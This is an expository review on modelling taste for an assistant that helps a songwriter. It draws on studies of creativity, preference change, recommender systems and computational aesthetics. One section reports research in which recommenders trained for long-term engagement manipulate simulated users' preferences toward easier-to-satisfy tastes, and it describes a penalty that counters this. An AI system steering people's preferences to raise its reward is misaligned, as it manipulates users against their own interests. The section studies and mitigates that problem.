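In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, and the case for a learned selector differs among them. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a sea shanty with a drum machine. The maker's past judgments still help here, and the main thing left to learn is how the two parts interact. Exploratory creativity works within the rules of a style, as when someone writes a new twelve-bar blues. Past judgments stay relevant because the style supplies much of the standard, though the songwriter may still find things in the style they didn't know they liked.

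Transformational creativity changes the rules a person works by. In Gaut and Livingston's account of Boden's view, the new idea must be one the person could not have had under the old rules, and dropping a deeper rule gives a more radical result. Schoenberg's abandonment of the home key is a standard example. The claim that standards form during the work is strongest for this kind of creativity, because people often judge music by the same rules they use to write it. A model trained on a composer's verdicts about tonal pieces would probably give an atonal piece a lower score for lacking a key.

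But a maker can change the rules for producing songs without changing the standard for judging them. A songwriter who has always valued surprise may drop the verse and chorus because that form no longer surprises anyone. A model with a good measure of surprise might even predict the break. Novitz raises a different objection to Boden, that some new ideas don't come from changing old rules. When Edward Jenner invented vaccination, there was no existing way of thinking about it for him to alter. Boden's categories are also easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, so an assistant can't rely on them to decide when to trust its model.

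### Art students and whole careers

*The Creative Vision* (Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, 1976) reports a study of 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, who were watched as they composed and drew a still life. Each student chose from 27 objects on two tables, arranged his choices on a third table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects he handled, how closely he examined them, how unusual his choices were and how late the final structure of the drawing appeared. Artists then rated the finished drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value.

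Students who explored more before they began to draw received higher ratings for originality, with a correlation of about 0.5. The link with craftsmanship was weaker. About seven years later, exploration in the original session still correlated with success as an artist at about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in success. Even if the researchers had traced all 31 students, the 95% confidence interval around 0.3 would run from about −0.06 to 0.59, so the long-term result is suggestive at best.

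The more original students put off deciding what the picture was about and worked it out through the objects, which Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called problem finding. This fits Collingwood and Schön. It also fits Campbell, because a student who handles more objects has more variations to select from. But confident or gifted students may also simply explore more. The researchers did not ask the students to judge a common set of pictures before and after the session, so the study can't show whether anyone's taste changed.

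In *Understanding the Onset of Hot Streaks Across Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2021), Lu Liu and colleagues studied the whole careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They looked for hot streaks, which are runs of works that do much better than the person's others, and measured success by auction prices, film ratings and citations. To measure variety, they used a neural network to compare the styles of artworks, looked at the plots and casts of films, and grouped scientific papers by topic. People's work tended to be unusually varied just before a hot streak and unusually focused once it had begun. Neither variety nor focus alone had the same association with a streak.

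Someone who tries many things and then settles on one might be discovering a fixed taste or forming a taste along the way. A painter might also settle on the style that sold, in which case the buyers made the selection. These observational data cover finished work and do not include the makers' own verdicts, but they suggest that the timing of a preference model's data matters. If the model is trained on choices from the varied period, they will look inconsistent, and it will treat much of the variation as noise. A model trained during the streak would fit well, but it would have learned the taste of a phase that may end.

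### Discovered or changed

If the songwriter's taste is generative, their standard at step t, u(t), and the work so far, w(t), together produce the next standard:

u(t+1) = f(u(t), w(t))

Here f stands for whatever process makes the change. Alternatively, the songwriter has a fixed standard but knows it only roughly. They act on an estimate of it, which improves with each draft. But the new estimate also depends on the old one and the work so far, so it follows a rule of the same form. In both cases, an outside observer would see a songwriter who keeps a dense arrangement in March and would throw it out in May.

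One test is to have the songwriter judge the March drafts again in May. If they had a fixed standard and knew it all along, as the simplest version of the selection account implies, the verdicts should match apart from ordinary inconsistency, which can be measured by asking for each verdict twice in March, a few days apart. If the songwriter reverses 10% of verdicts within March and 40% by May, either the standard or the songwriter's knowledge of it has changed. The test can't distinguish between the two, because both would produce reversals. Asking the songwriter whether they were wrong in March or wanted something different then may not help much either, since Schön's historical revisionism can affect makers as well as researchers.

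Changing the order of the work gives a sharper test. Suppose a group of songwriters all begin by wanting about eight instruments in an arrangement. Each makes one draft with six instruments and one with two, in random order. If making a draft moves a songwriter's ideal halfway towards that draft, those who start with six instruments go from 8 to 7 and then to 4.5. Those who start with two go from 8 to 5 and then to 5.5. Their ideals end up one instrument apart, even though they made the same drafts.

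Suppose each songwriter has a fixed ideal and is learning what it is. They infer from working with six instruments that the ideal is 4, and from working with two that it is 5. If they give both drafts equal weight, they arrive at 4.5 in either order. A difference between the groups would therefore be evidence that their ideals changed, but not conclusive evidence, because people may give more weight to whatever they learned last. Playing everyone both drafts again before the final judgement would reduce this problem. The experiment would also need people who hear the drafts without making them, because exposure alone can change what listeners like.

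Researchers could also test whether the songwriter's standard existed before the work began. At the start of a project, they would play the songwriter a wide range of other people's songs and record which ones the songwriter liked. Afterwards, they would pick out the songs most like the finished one. If the songwriter had liked those songs from the beginning, they already had a standard by which they would like the result, and the work helped them reach it. If they had disliked those songs at first but now liked them, and people who made nothing showed no such shift, that would suggest the standard had changed, although the songwriter might instead have misapplied a fixed standard at first.

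Psychologists have faced a simpler version of this problem. In experiments dating back to Jack Brehm's in 1956, people rate some objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The rating of the chosen object usually rises, and that of the rejected one falls. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that this pattern, which psychologists had taken for decades as proof that choosing changes preferences, can appear even when preferences stay the same. The first ratings contain errors, so a person may prefer one of two objects they rated equally. They will tend to choose that object and to rate it higher the second time.

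Their remedy was to add a group who rate everything twice before choosing. If the ratings spread apart in that group too, the choice can't have been the cause. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman et al., 2021) pooled 43 studies that guard against the error and still found an effect of choosing. So a single choice can change what someone likes, at least slightly. Months of work on a song might change the writer's preferences more, though picking one of two objects is much simpler than writing.

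An assistant should treat old verdicts differently in the two cases. If the songwriter has been discovering a fixed standard, the March verdicts are rough evidence of what they want in May, and later verdicts deserve more weight because the songwriter knew more when giving them. If the standard has changed, the March verdicts may accurately record a taste the songwriter no longer has. They would still be useful for learning f, and a model that had learned f could predict a change of taste, much as a model that remembered the last three songs predicted the switch from style A to style B. But f takes the work as an input, and the model may have no evidence about how a song unlike the earlier ones would affect the songwriter.

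An assistant that writes drafts also contributes to w. If the songwriter's standard is fixed, a poor suggestion wastes their time or slows their learning. If the standard changes, the suggestion helps determine what they will want afterwards. This raises the question of whether the assistant should serve the earlier standard or the later one, which philosophers have discussed in work on aspiration and transformative experience. In the instrument example, an assistant could leave the songwriter wanting one more instrument just by offering the two-instrument draft first.

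## Recommender systems: predicting taste among existing items

Recommender systems suggest films, songs and products based on people's past choices. They provide some of the best evidence on how well software can learn a person's taste, and their users rarely make anything. A viewer's taste may change over the years, but a songwriter's may also change in the course of writing a song. A viewer's taste is therefore easier to model than a songwriter's, and the problems that arise in modeling viewers will probably arise with songwriters too.

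### Filling gaps with other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from the choices or ratings of many people. A standard version, matrix factorisation, gives each person and each item a short list of numbers and predicts ratings by multiplying them. Suppose three people have rated some of four films out of five:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
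| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Ben | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | – |
| Cleo | 4 | ? | 2 | – |

To predict what Cleo will think of film B, we first subtract 3, roughly the average, from every rating. Ana's ratings become +2, +1 and −2, Ben's become −1, −0.5 and +1, and Cleo's become +1 and −1. We then look for one number for each person and one for each film, so that multiplying a person's number by a film's number gives that person's adjusted rating of the film. One solution gives the films A, B and C the numbers 1, 0.5 and −1, and gives Ana 2, Ben −1 and Cleo 1. For Ana and film B, 2 × 0.5 is +1, and adding back the 3 gives 4 stars, which matches her rating. For Cleo and film B, 1 × 0.5 is +0.5, so the prediction is 3.5 stars.

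Software finds such numbers by repeated correction. Suppose it starts with 1 for Ana and 1 for film A. Their product is 1, but Ana's rating was 2 above average, so the error is 1. The software raises each number by the error times the other number times a small step. With a step of 0.1, both numbers become 1.1 and their product rises to 1.21. Repeating this many times over all the ratings reduces the errors. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for, so films with positive numbers might be comedies or might share a trait that has no name.

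Nobody has rated film D, so the software has no errors from which to correct the film's number. Any number would fit the table, just as any weight on extra singers would fit the songwriter's log. In *You Know What You Will Like*, a study of film ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) built a larger model of this kind, with 64 numbers per film and separate adjustments for each film's general appeal and each person's generosity. A film without ratings gets neither the 64 numbers nor an appeal adjustment. That leaves only the overall average and the person's generosity, so for any one person the model predicts the same rating for every unrated film and cannot rank them.

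A few ratings can be enough to place a film. Suppose Ana gives film D 4 stars and Ben gives it 3.5. If a is the film's general appeal and q is its number, then a + 2q = 1 and a − q = 0.5. This makes q about 0.17 and a about 0.67, and the prediction for Cleo is 3.8 stars. With only Ana's rating, we couldn't tell a film that everyone likes from a film for people like Ana. Real ratings are noisy, so in practice it takes more than two. A song that a songwriter finished this morning can't be placed this way because no one has rated it, and it may get no ratings until release.

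### Adding a description of the item

Content features describe an item directly, for example by genre, length or director. If Ana's ratings show that she likes comedies, a model with a genre feature can score a new comedy before anyone has seen it. But the model can't learn anything about a feature that never varied in the data.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, tested both kinds of information on purchases that were new to the customer. They had 311,089 transaction records from 23,721 customers of an online drinks retailer in Taiwan, and sorted the wines into categories by region, grape and price. They counted a customer who had bought one category and not another as preferring the first, and fitted a model with the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry. They gave more weight to comparisons between categories that customers seldom encounter, since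 a customer may never have noticed the category they didn't buy. They then recommended to each customer ten categories that the customer had not bought in the training data, and checked these against purchases they had held back.

| Basis for the ten recommendations | Share of the customer's new categories found | Share of the ten that the customer bought |
|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity | 7.6% | 2.5% |
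| Features only | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Purchase patterns only | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Features and purchase patterns | 9.1% | 3.0% |

The combined model found about a fifth more of the new purchases than a list of bestsellers did. Either half of the model alone did about half as well as the bestsellers, which are hard to beat in a market where Bordeaux and Burgundy account for much of the demand. The percentages are low partly because people seldom buy wine, and the average customer placed fewer than three orders a year. Chen, Fuh and Tsai left out categories that were missing from the training data, because the model could not rank them, so every category in the test had already sold to somebody. The feature half could in principle have scored a new combination of a familiar region, grape and price, but the test doesn't show how well features work for such combinations, where they are needed most.

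Features of people and items, such as age and product category, do not always help predict taste among existing items. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. The two that used these features predicted no better than the rest. When many people have already bought an item, their purchases may provide most of the information that a category label would.

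### Asking people what they expect to like

Chen and colleagues compared recommender systems' predictions with viewers' own expectations of how much they would like films they had not seen. The data came from MovieLens, a non-commercial site run by a research laboratory at the University of Minnesota, where members rate films from half a star to five stars. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the homepage showed members the title of a film and asked whether they had seen it. If they had not, it asked how they thought they would rate the film and how sure they were.

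The site showed this prompt 3.0 million times, and 98.8% of the prompts went unanswered. Members made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these, made by 277 members, the member later rated the film, at least a day and a median of 58 days after the forecast. Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with three recommenders that they trained on up to 33 million ratings and updated with everything the member had rated so far. One used matrix factorisation. Another, the neighbourhood model, used the member's ratings of the 20 most similar films. The third combined all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member.

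| Forecaster | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A correlation of 1 means that forecasts and ratings rose in perfect step, and 0 means that they had no linear relation. Pairwise accuracy is how often a forecaster correctly picks which of two films the member went on to prefer, where guessing scores 50%. The members had the highest correlation and the smallest error. Their forecasts also reflected more than a film's general quality. When the rating predicted from the member's and the film's averages is subtracted, the members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained, compared with 0.47 for the best machine.

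MovieLens scored low partly because of how the films were chosen. The site drew 445 of the 551 films from the hundred it ranked highest for each member, so its predictions were close together and could do little to separate good films from bad. On the 60 films from a broader sample, its correlation was 0.54, still below the members' 0.84.

The trained recommenders came closer to the members at ordering a single member's films. Their pairwise accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below the members', but only 77 members had rated two films differently, and a gap of that size could be chance. The correlation within a single member's films was 0.50 for the member and 0.48 for the combined model. These figures are more relevant than the headline correlation to an assistant that ranks drafts for one songwriter, because it has to do the same kind of ordering. When at least 90 days had passed between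 forecast and rating, the members lost their lead. They ordered 56% of pairs correctly and the neighbourhood model 73%, though this comparison involved only 27 members.

The algorithms also did well on old, popular films. In 238 cases, a member said they had not seen a film that they had in fact rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years before. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the forgotten ratings, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorisation and 0.73 for the neighbourhood model. Compared with the main sample, these films had twice as many earlier ratings, with a median of nearly 19,000, and the members had rated about four times as many films. The forecasts could not have influenced ratings that already existed, so this test also makes it less likely that members in the main sample did well because they later rated films to match their own forecasts.

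The members' advantage was clearest where data were scarce. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, their correlation was 0.65, against 0.41 for matrix factorisation and 0.13 for MovieLens. Their lead also seemed larger in genres they seldom rated, though the evidence for this was weaker. It was not detectably larger for recent releases, perhaps because the members knew little about those films either.

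Adding the member's forecast to all the machine information reduced the squared error by 26%. Members' earlier forecasts about other films could not replace it, even when Chen and colleagues gave more weight to similar films. A member may have seen the trailer or heard about the film from a friend, and neither would appear in any record of their taste. If the same is true of songwriters, an assistant can't ask about their expectations once and reuse the answers for every later song.

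The main weakness of the study is selection. Members rated the films they chose to watch, which were mostly films they expected to like. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had forecast at five stars and only 0.6% of those they had forecast at one. Chen and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the forecasts for films that members never rated, and the members' lead grew, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.53 for matrix factorisation. This correction works only if, given the other recorded information, the decision to rate a film doesn't depend on how much the member liked it, but members who hate a film may well not bother to rate it. The people who answered the prompt were also enthusiasts, who may know their own taste unusually well. The study did not test recommenders built on deep learning or language models, which might have done better.

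### Evidence that people forecast badly

Psychologists have often found that people are poor judges of what they will enjoy. In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) asked people to predict their future liking, and the participants misjudged how it would change with repeated exposure. A songwriter may hear the same chorus hundreds of times before finishing a song, so they could easily make this kind of mistake.

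*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested whether people predict their reaction to an event better from information about the event or from another person's reaction to it. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to *Time*, some saw a photograph and a short profile of the man, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. The women who saw the rating predicted more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, gave the same result. Participants in both experiments believed that information about the event itself would be more useful. The speed-dating experiment had only 25 forecasters, but a grant report on Grantome describes a replication with a Korean sample.

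Collaborative filtering resembles the second group's forecasts, since it predicts one person's reaction from other people's. But the experiments differed from MovieLens in ways that make it less clear that a recommender should predict better than the site's members. Gilbert et al. gave each person one kind of information and withheld the other, while a MovieLens member could draw on reviews and friends' opinions as well as their own reaction to the premise. The participants also had to imagine an encounter with a stranger, whereas a MovieLens member had often seen hundreds of films. *Predicting Future Feelings*, though part of the literature on forecasting errors, describes the great majority of people's predictions about their own feelings as reasonably accurate. People know, for instance, that they will feel bad if they lose their job.

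Both sets of findings suggest that a songwriter's expectations are more accurate when the song is close to something they know. They might correctly predict how much they would like a familiar ballad with a second singer, but not how they would feel about the same ballad after a month of mixing it. For a kind of music they have never heard, they would have neither their own experience nor another listener's reaction to base a prediction on.

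### What better algorithms do for less popular titles

Recommenders have less information about less popular items, and Film D is an extreme case. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers that measured the effects of improving the algorithms. For 60 days between February and April 2025, one group kept the starting version of the recommender, while the other received each update as Netflix released it. Netflix employed all six researchers.

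The updates moved both recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. Nearly all of the gain went to other titles in the upper half of the popularity ranking, and the bottom half barely changed. Subscribers with the updates watched 0.37% more hours, about two extra minutes for someone who watches ten hours a week, and started 1.2% more distinct titles. They finished more titles and gave more positive ratings in total, but the average title suited them about as well as before.

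Aridor and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a recommender suggests a hit whenever it fails to identify the title a subscriber would like best. Suppose that of 100 subscribers, 60 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular title and 10 a niche one. If the recommender identifies half of the 30 and a tenth of the 10, it suggests 15 moderately popular titles, 1 niche title and 84 hits. If both success rates rise by ten percentage points, it suggests 18 moderately popular titles, 2 niche titles and 80 hits. The moderately popular titles gain more because more people like them best. In practice, the success rate for niche titles probably rises by less, since few people have watched them.

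Better algorithms can therefore do more with limited data, but they still need some. Two months of updates is a small change, and a larger change in method might help more with the least popular titles, though even those have a larger audience than an unreleased song.

### When recommendations shape the data

A recommender learns from people's choices among items, but it has often selected those items itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case where this hid what people liked. In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform made these videos more likely to appear to a randomly chosen group of users between 1 and 5 a.m., until each person had received one. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign,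 and overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. These people rarely saw such videos, so the recommender had little evidence that they liked them and kept showing them few. Their reactions to the campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more. The extra videos may also have created some of the new interest, which would be difficult to distinguish from a taste people already had.

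Barlacchi and colleagues simulated this loop over two years, retraining each of eight recommenders every month on simulated users' choices. They varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. At the end, users who followed them more often generally had more varied consumption, especially in the music data. But each user's consumption became less varied over time, whichever recommender they used.

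This happened even when users never followed a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The simulated users made their independent choices from a list in which 40% of the items were ones they had often chosen before and another 40% were generally popular, which favours repetition from the start. The simulation shows how habits can accumulate, but doesn't establish that recommenders narrow the taste of real people. There is stronger evidence about the whole population in the Amazon data, where following recommendations more often generally concentrated purchases on fewer items.

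Other people's choices can also influence the data. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were divided at random among eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

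Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, although the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners. The best songs, as measured by independent downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers reversed the true popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

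A recommender trained on downloads from one world would score some songs higher than a recommender trained on downloads from another. Both sets of scores would accurately reflect what people had downloaded, but part of some songs' scores would come from early luck rather than from the songs themselves. The same problem could arise when an assistant uses other people's choices to fill gaps in what it has learned about a songwriter.

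### When recommendations change what people want

A recommender may also change people's preferences. If its developers reward it for long-term engagement, it can earn the same reward by finding what people like or by moving them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

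"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" proposed comparing the preferences that a recommender produces with those that people would have developed without it, which it approximated by showing users random items. Suppose a listener now values each dance track at 3 but would have valued it at 1 without the recommender. Each dance track played adds 2 to the measured shift, so ten tracks add 20. A developer can subtract this total from the recommender's reward as a penalty. In simulation, recommenders trained with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. The penalty is cautious because it also counts changes that a person would welcome.

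Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. It did almost as well as a method given the true rule for those changes, which is encouraging for learning f, the function that turns a songwriter's present standard into the next one. But they assumed they knew how users' choices depend on their preferences, and they simulated the users. They note that nobody has yet measured how much harmful influence real recommenders have.

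### From viewers to makers

Everyone in these studies chose from a catalogue of items that other people could already have tried. Collaborative filtering is accurate mainly because it uses those people's ratings, and a songwriter's draft has none because nobody else has heard it. A developer could borrow the scores of the released songs that sound most like the draft, since those scores draw on other people's ratings. This should work well for a jingle that resembles many earlier ones but poorly for a song unlike any before it, because the closest released songs may differ from the draft in the one respect that matters.

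People's forecasts in the MovieLens results were most useful where the software had least data, which gives some reason to ask the songwriter directly. But MovieLens members were predicting their reaction to a finished film that they could not change. A songwriter who expects to like a chorus can keep rewriting it until they do, or decide while writing that they no longer want one. Their forecast may be as much a plan as a prediction, and we cannot infer its accuracy from the correlation of 0.69 for films.

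Feedback loops carry over more directly, since an assistant that keeps offering ballads learns little about anything else. Makers, unlike viewers, can supply the missing evidence themselves. A songwriter can write the song the assistant didn't offer, while a Netflix subscriber who wants something missing from the catalogue can only search for it or give up.

A system's influence on preferences is harder to judge for a maker than for a viewer. Showing a viewer random recommendations gives at least a rough idea of how their taste would have developed without the system. When a songwriter works with an assistant, their taste may change because of the song, and they may want it to. To separate the assistant's influence from the song's, we would need to know how the songwriter would have written the same song alone. A randomised experiment could estimate the average difference across many songwriters,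 but not the difference for any one of them.

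## Computational aesthetics: how much of liking can be predicted

If only the songwriter has heard a song, there are no ratings from other listeners, so a model has to predict the songwriter's liking from the song itself. Researchers in computational aesthetics attempt this kind of prediction, mostly with pictures. Psychologists have measured how much people agree with each other about what they like, and how much they agree with their own judgments a week later. Their results limit how accurately any such model can predict liking.

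### Two early formulas

The mathematician George Birkhoff proposed a formula for beauty in his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* (Brachmann and Redies, 2017) gives it as M = O/C, where M is aesthetic value, O is order and C is complexity. For polygons, Birkhoff measured complexity by the number of straight lines in the outline and awarded points for symmetry and other kinds of order. A square has four lines and earns six points, so it scores 1.5, the highest of his 90 polygons. Psychologists who compared his scores with people's preferences generally found weak agreement. In the 1940s, Hans Eysenck suggested multiplying order by complexity instead.

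The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in the 1970s that people most enjoy things that arouse them moderately. Novelty and complexity both raise arousal, so liking should rise and then fall as either increases, in an inverted U. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, tests of the theory gave mixed results at best, and researchers have mostly abandoned it. Some simpler generalisations have lasted. For example, people on average prefer curves to angles and symmetry to asymmetry.

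An average can also suggest a rule that no individual follows. Suppose half of a group rate a simple pattern 6, a moderately complex one 5 and a very complex one 2, while the other half rate them 2, 5 and 6. The averages of 4, 5 and 4 form an inverted U, although nobody in the group likes the middle pattern best.

### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Shared taste is the part of liking that most people have in common, and private taste is the stable part specific to one person. Ratings also contain noise, because people don't always give the same picture the same rating. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp separated the three in a 2006 study by having people rate the same faces twice.

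Suppose Ana and Ben rate three pictures from 1 to 7, and both give exactly the same ratings a week later:

| | Picture P | Picture Q | Picture R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The overall average is 4. The pictures' averages differ from it by 1, 0 and −1, and the mean of the squares of these numbers is 0.67. This is the shared part. Ana's ratings differ from the pictures' averages by 1, −2 and 1, and Ben's differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The mean square is 2, which is the private part. Hönekopp's beholder index is the private part as a fraction of the two together:

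beholder index = private / (private + shared) = 2 / (2 + 0.67) = 0.75

The index runs from 0, where all stable differences in liking are shared, to 1, where they are all private. If Ana and Ben had given quite different ratings the second time, much of the 2 would have been noise, which the index leaves out. With so few raters and pictures, a proper estimate would also correct for chance. A second version of the index counts generosity as part of private taste. If Ana had rated every picture one point higher, the first version would stay at 0.75 and the second would be 0.77.

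Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied this method to 95 women, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among those who judged by their own taste, the index was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces. Hönekopp had found that private and shared taste mattered about equally for faces, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the shared part at 50% for faces and 10% for abstract art. The figures vary, but people clearly agree much less about abstract art than about faces.

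Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to judge by what people in general would like. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for the faces and 0.64 for the paintings. So people seem to have a good idea of which faces others find attractive, but a weaker idea of which abstract paintings others like. Most of the women were psychology students in Vienna and none was an art expert, so the results may not hold for everyone.

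Expertise may matter less than one would expect. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) had 50 art history students and 50 psychology students rate three abstract works on 14 scales. The participants mostly agreed on whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales, including how much they liked it. Training in art history made little difference.

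The index also depends on which pictures people rate. If the pictures have about the same general appeal, shared taste explains little of the difference in ratings, and private taste looks larger. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose paintings with a wide range of appeal. A songwriter's 200 drafts probably vary less in appeal, so other people's opinions might be an even poorer guide to which of them the songwriter prefers.

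### The ceiling on prediction

The women's two ratings of the same picture correlated on average at 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for paintings. No model can be expected to predict the random part of a rating, so even a perfect model of someone's taste would make mistakes.

We can estimate this ceiling from the figures that Leder and colleagues report. For the paintings, the shared part was 0.46, the private part 1.34 and the noise 0.65, for a total of 2.45. A perfect model of shared taste would account for 0.46 of this, or 19%. Its correlation with a person's ratings would be the square root of that share, about 0.43. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 50% plus arcsin(r)/180°. The arcsine of 0.43 is about 26°, so the model's pairwise accuracy would be about 64%.

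| What a perfect model knows | Correlation with one person's ratings | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings, shared taste only | 0.43 | 64% |
| Paintings, shared and private taste | 0.86 | 83% |
| Faces, shared taste only | 0.71 | 75% |
| Faces, shared and private taste | 0.89 | 85% |

Even the best model that ignores who is looking could not do much better than 64% for abstract paintings. Knowing the viewer's private taste could add up to 19 points for these paintings, but only up to 10 for faces.

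These ceilings assume that taste stayed the same for a week. If someone came to like a painting more in that time, the method would count the change as noise, and the ceiling would be too low for a model that could follow the change. If people remembered their first ratings and repeated them, the ceiling would be too high.

### Predicting liking from features

Early systems for predicting ratings used features that researchers chose by hand. Brachmann and Redies describe one by Datta and colleagues, who collected 3,581 photographs from the website Photo.net and tried to separate the highly rated ones from the rest. Of the 56 features they began with, average hue, average brightness and a measure of the rule of thirds contributed most. In another system the most useful feature was blur. Later researchers got better results with features from neural networks trained to recognise objects rather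 than to judge beauty. All these systems predicted what a community of users liked, which is mostly shared taste.

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, predicted how much individuals would like paintings. Six people each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3 while in a brain scanner. The model describes a painting by simple visual features, such as hue and contrast, and by four more abstract ones: how concrete, how dynamic and how hot it is, and whether its emotion is positive or negative. It then adds up these features, with different weights for each person. In this model, individual taste consists entirely of the weights, so two viewers can agree that a painting is hot and dynamic, yet one can like it for that reason while the other dislikes it.

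The model did better than chance for all six people at predicting ratings of paintings it had not been fitted to. A neural network trained first to recognise objects and then on average art ratings did about as well. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that such a network comes to represent many of the simpler model's features without being trained to. This is good evidence that a weighted sum captures something real about liking. But each person saw each painting only once, so the experiment can't show how close either model came to the highest accuracy possible. The paintings also came largely from four familiar categories, such as Cubism and Impressionism, and a new painting in the test usually resembled many that the model had been fitted to.

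Visual features can also predict liking for films, but less accurately when viewers' tastes differ more. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* describes models that were trained on a group's average responses and then used to predict the responses of a viewer outside the group. The models were more accurate for the documentary *Home* than for *Loving Vincent*, a film animated in oil paint.

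### A personalised model and a gain of two points

For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent image generators. The images included portraits, still lifes and food photography. About 200 people took part, and around 15 of them rated each image on a slider from bad to excellent.

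The PAMELA model predicts a rating from the image, the prompt that produced it, facts about the viewer such as age and gender, and a list of numbers that represents the viewer's taste. A new viewer has no such list, so PAMELA builds one from 15 images they have rated. It averages the numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to the ones they rated highly. It then finds the five earlier viewers with the most similar averages and blends their lists to make the new one. Unlike plain collaborative filtering, PAMELA can score an image that nobody has rated.

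Maerten and colleagues tested it on 27 new viewers and compared it with general models, which give an image the same score whoever is looking:

| Model | Accuracy on pairs rated by one viewer | Accuracy on average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| LAION | 51.1% | 51.6% |

PAMELA beat the best general model, HPSv3, by 2 points at predicting what individual viewers like. This small gain from knowing who the viewer is has several possible explanations.

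A general model can predict many pairs without personalisation because nearly everyone prefers the same image. Maerten and colleagues also tested PAMELA separately on pairs on which viewers disagreed, and it was right 55.2% of the time. A general model is right on about half of these pairs, because whichever image it favours will suit one viewer and not the other. If such pairs made up 40% of a test and two models did equally well on the rest, a 5-point lead on the disputed pairs would be only a 2-point lead overall.

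Noise in the ratings must also lower the measured accuracy. A viewer who rates two images almost equally on a slider may not prefer either, but the test still counts one as preferred. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, but its lead over HPSv3 widened only slightly, so noise does not explain most of the shortfall in personalisation.

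Fifteen ratings may be too few. PAMELA was right on 61.4% of disputed pairs for viewers whose earlier ratings were in its training data, about twice as far above chance as for new viewers. The way it builds a profile may also waste some of the 15 ratings. If a viewer gives a landscape 80 out of 100 and a portrait 20, their profile is four-fifths landscape and one-fifth portrait, so the portrait they disliked still moves the profile towards portraits.

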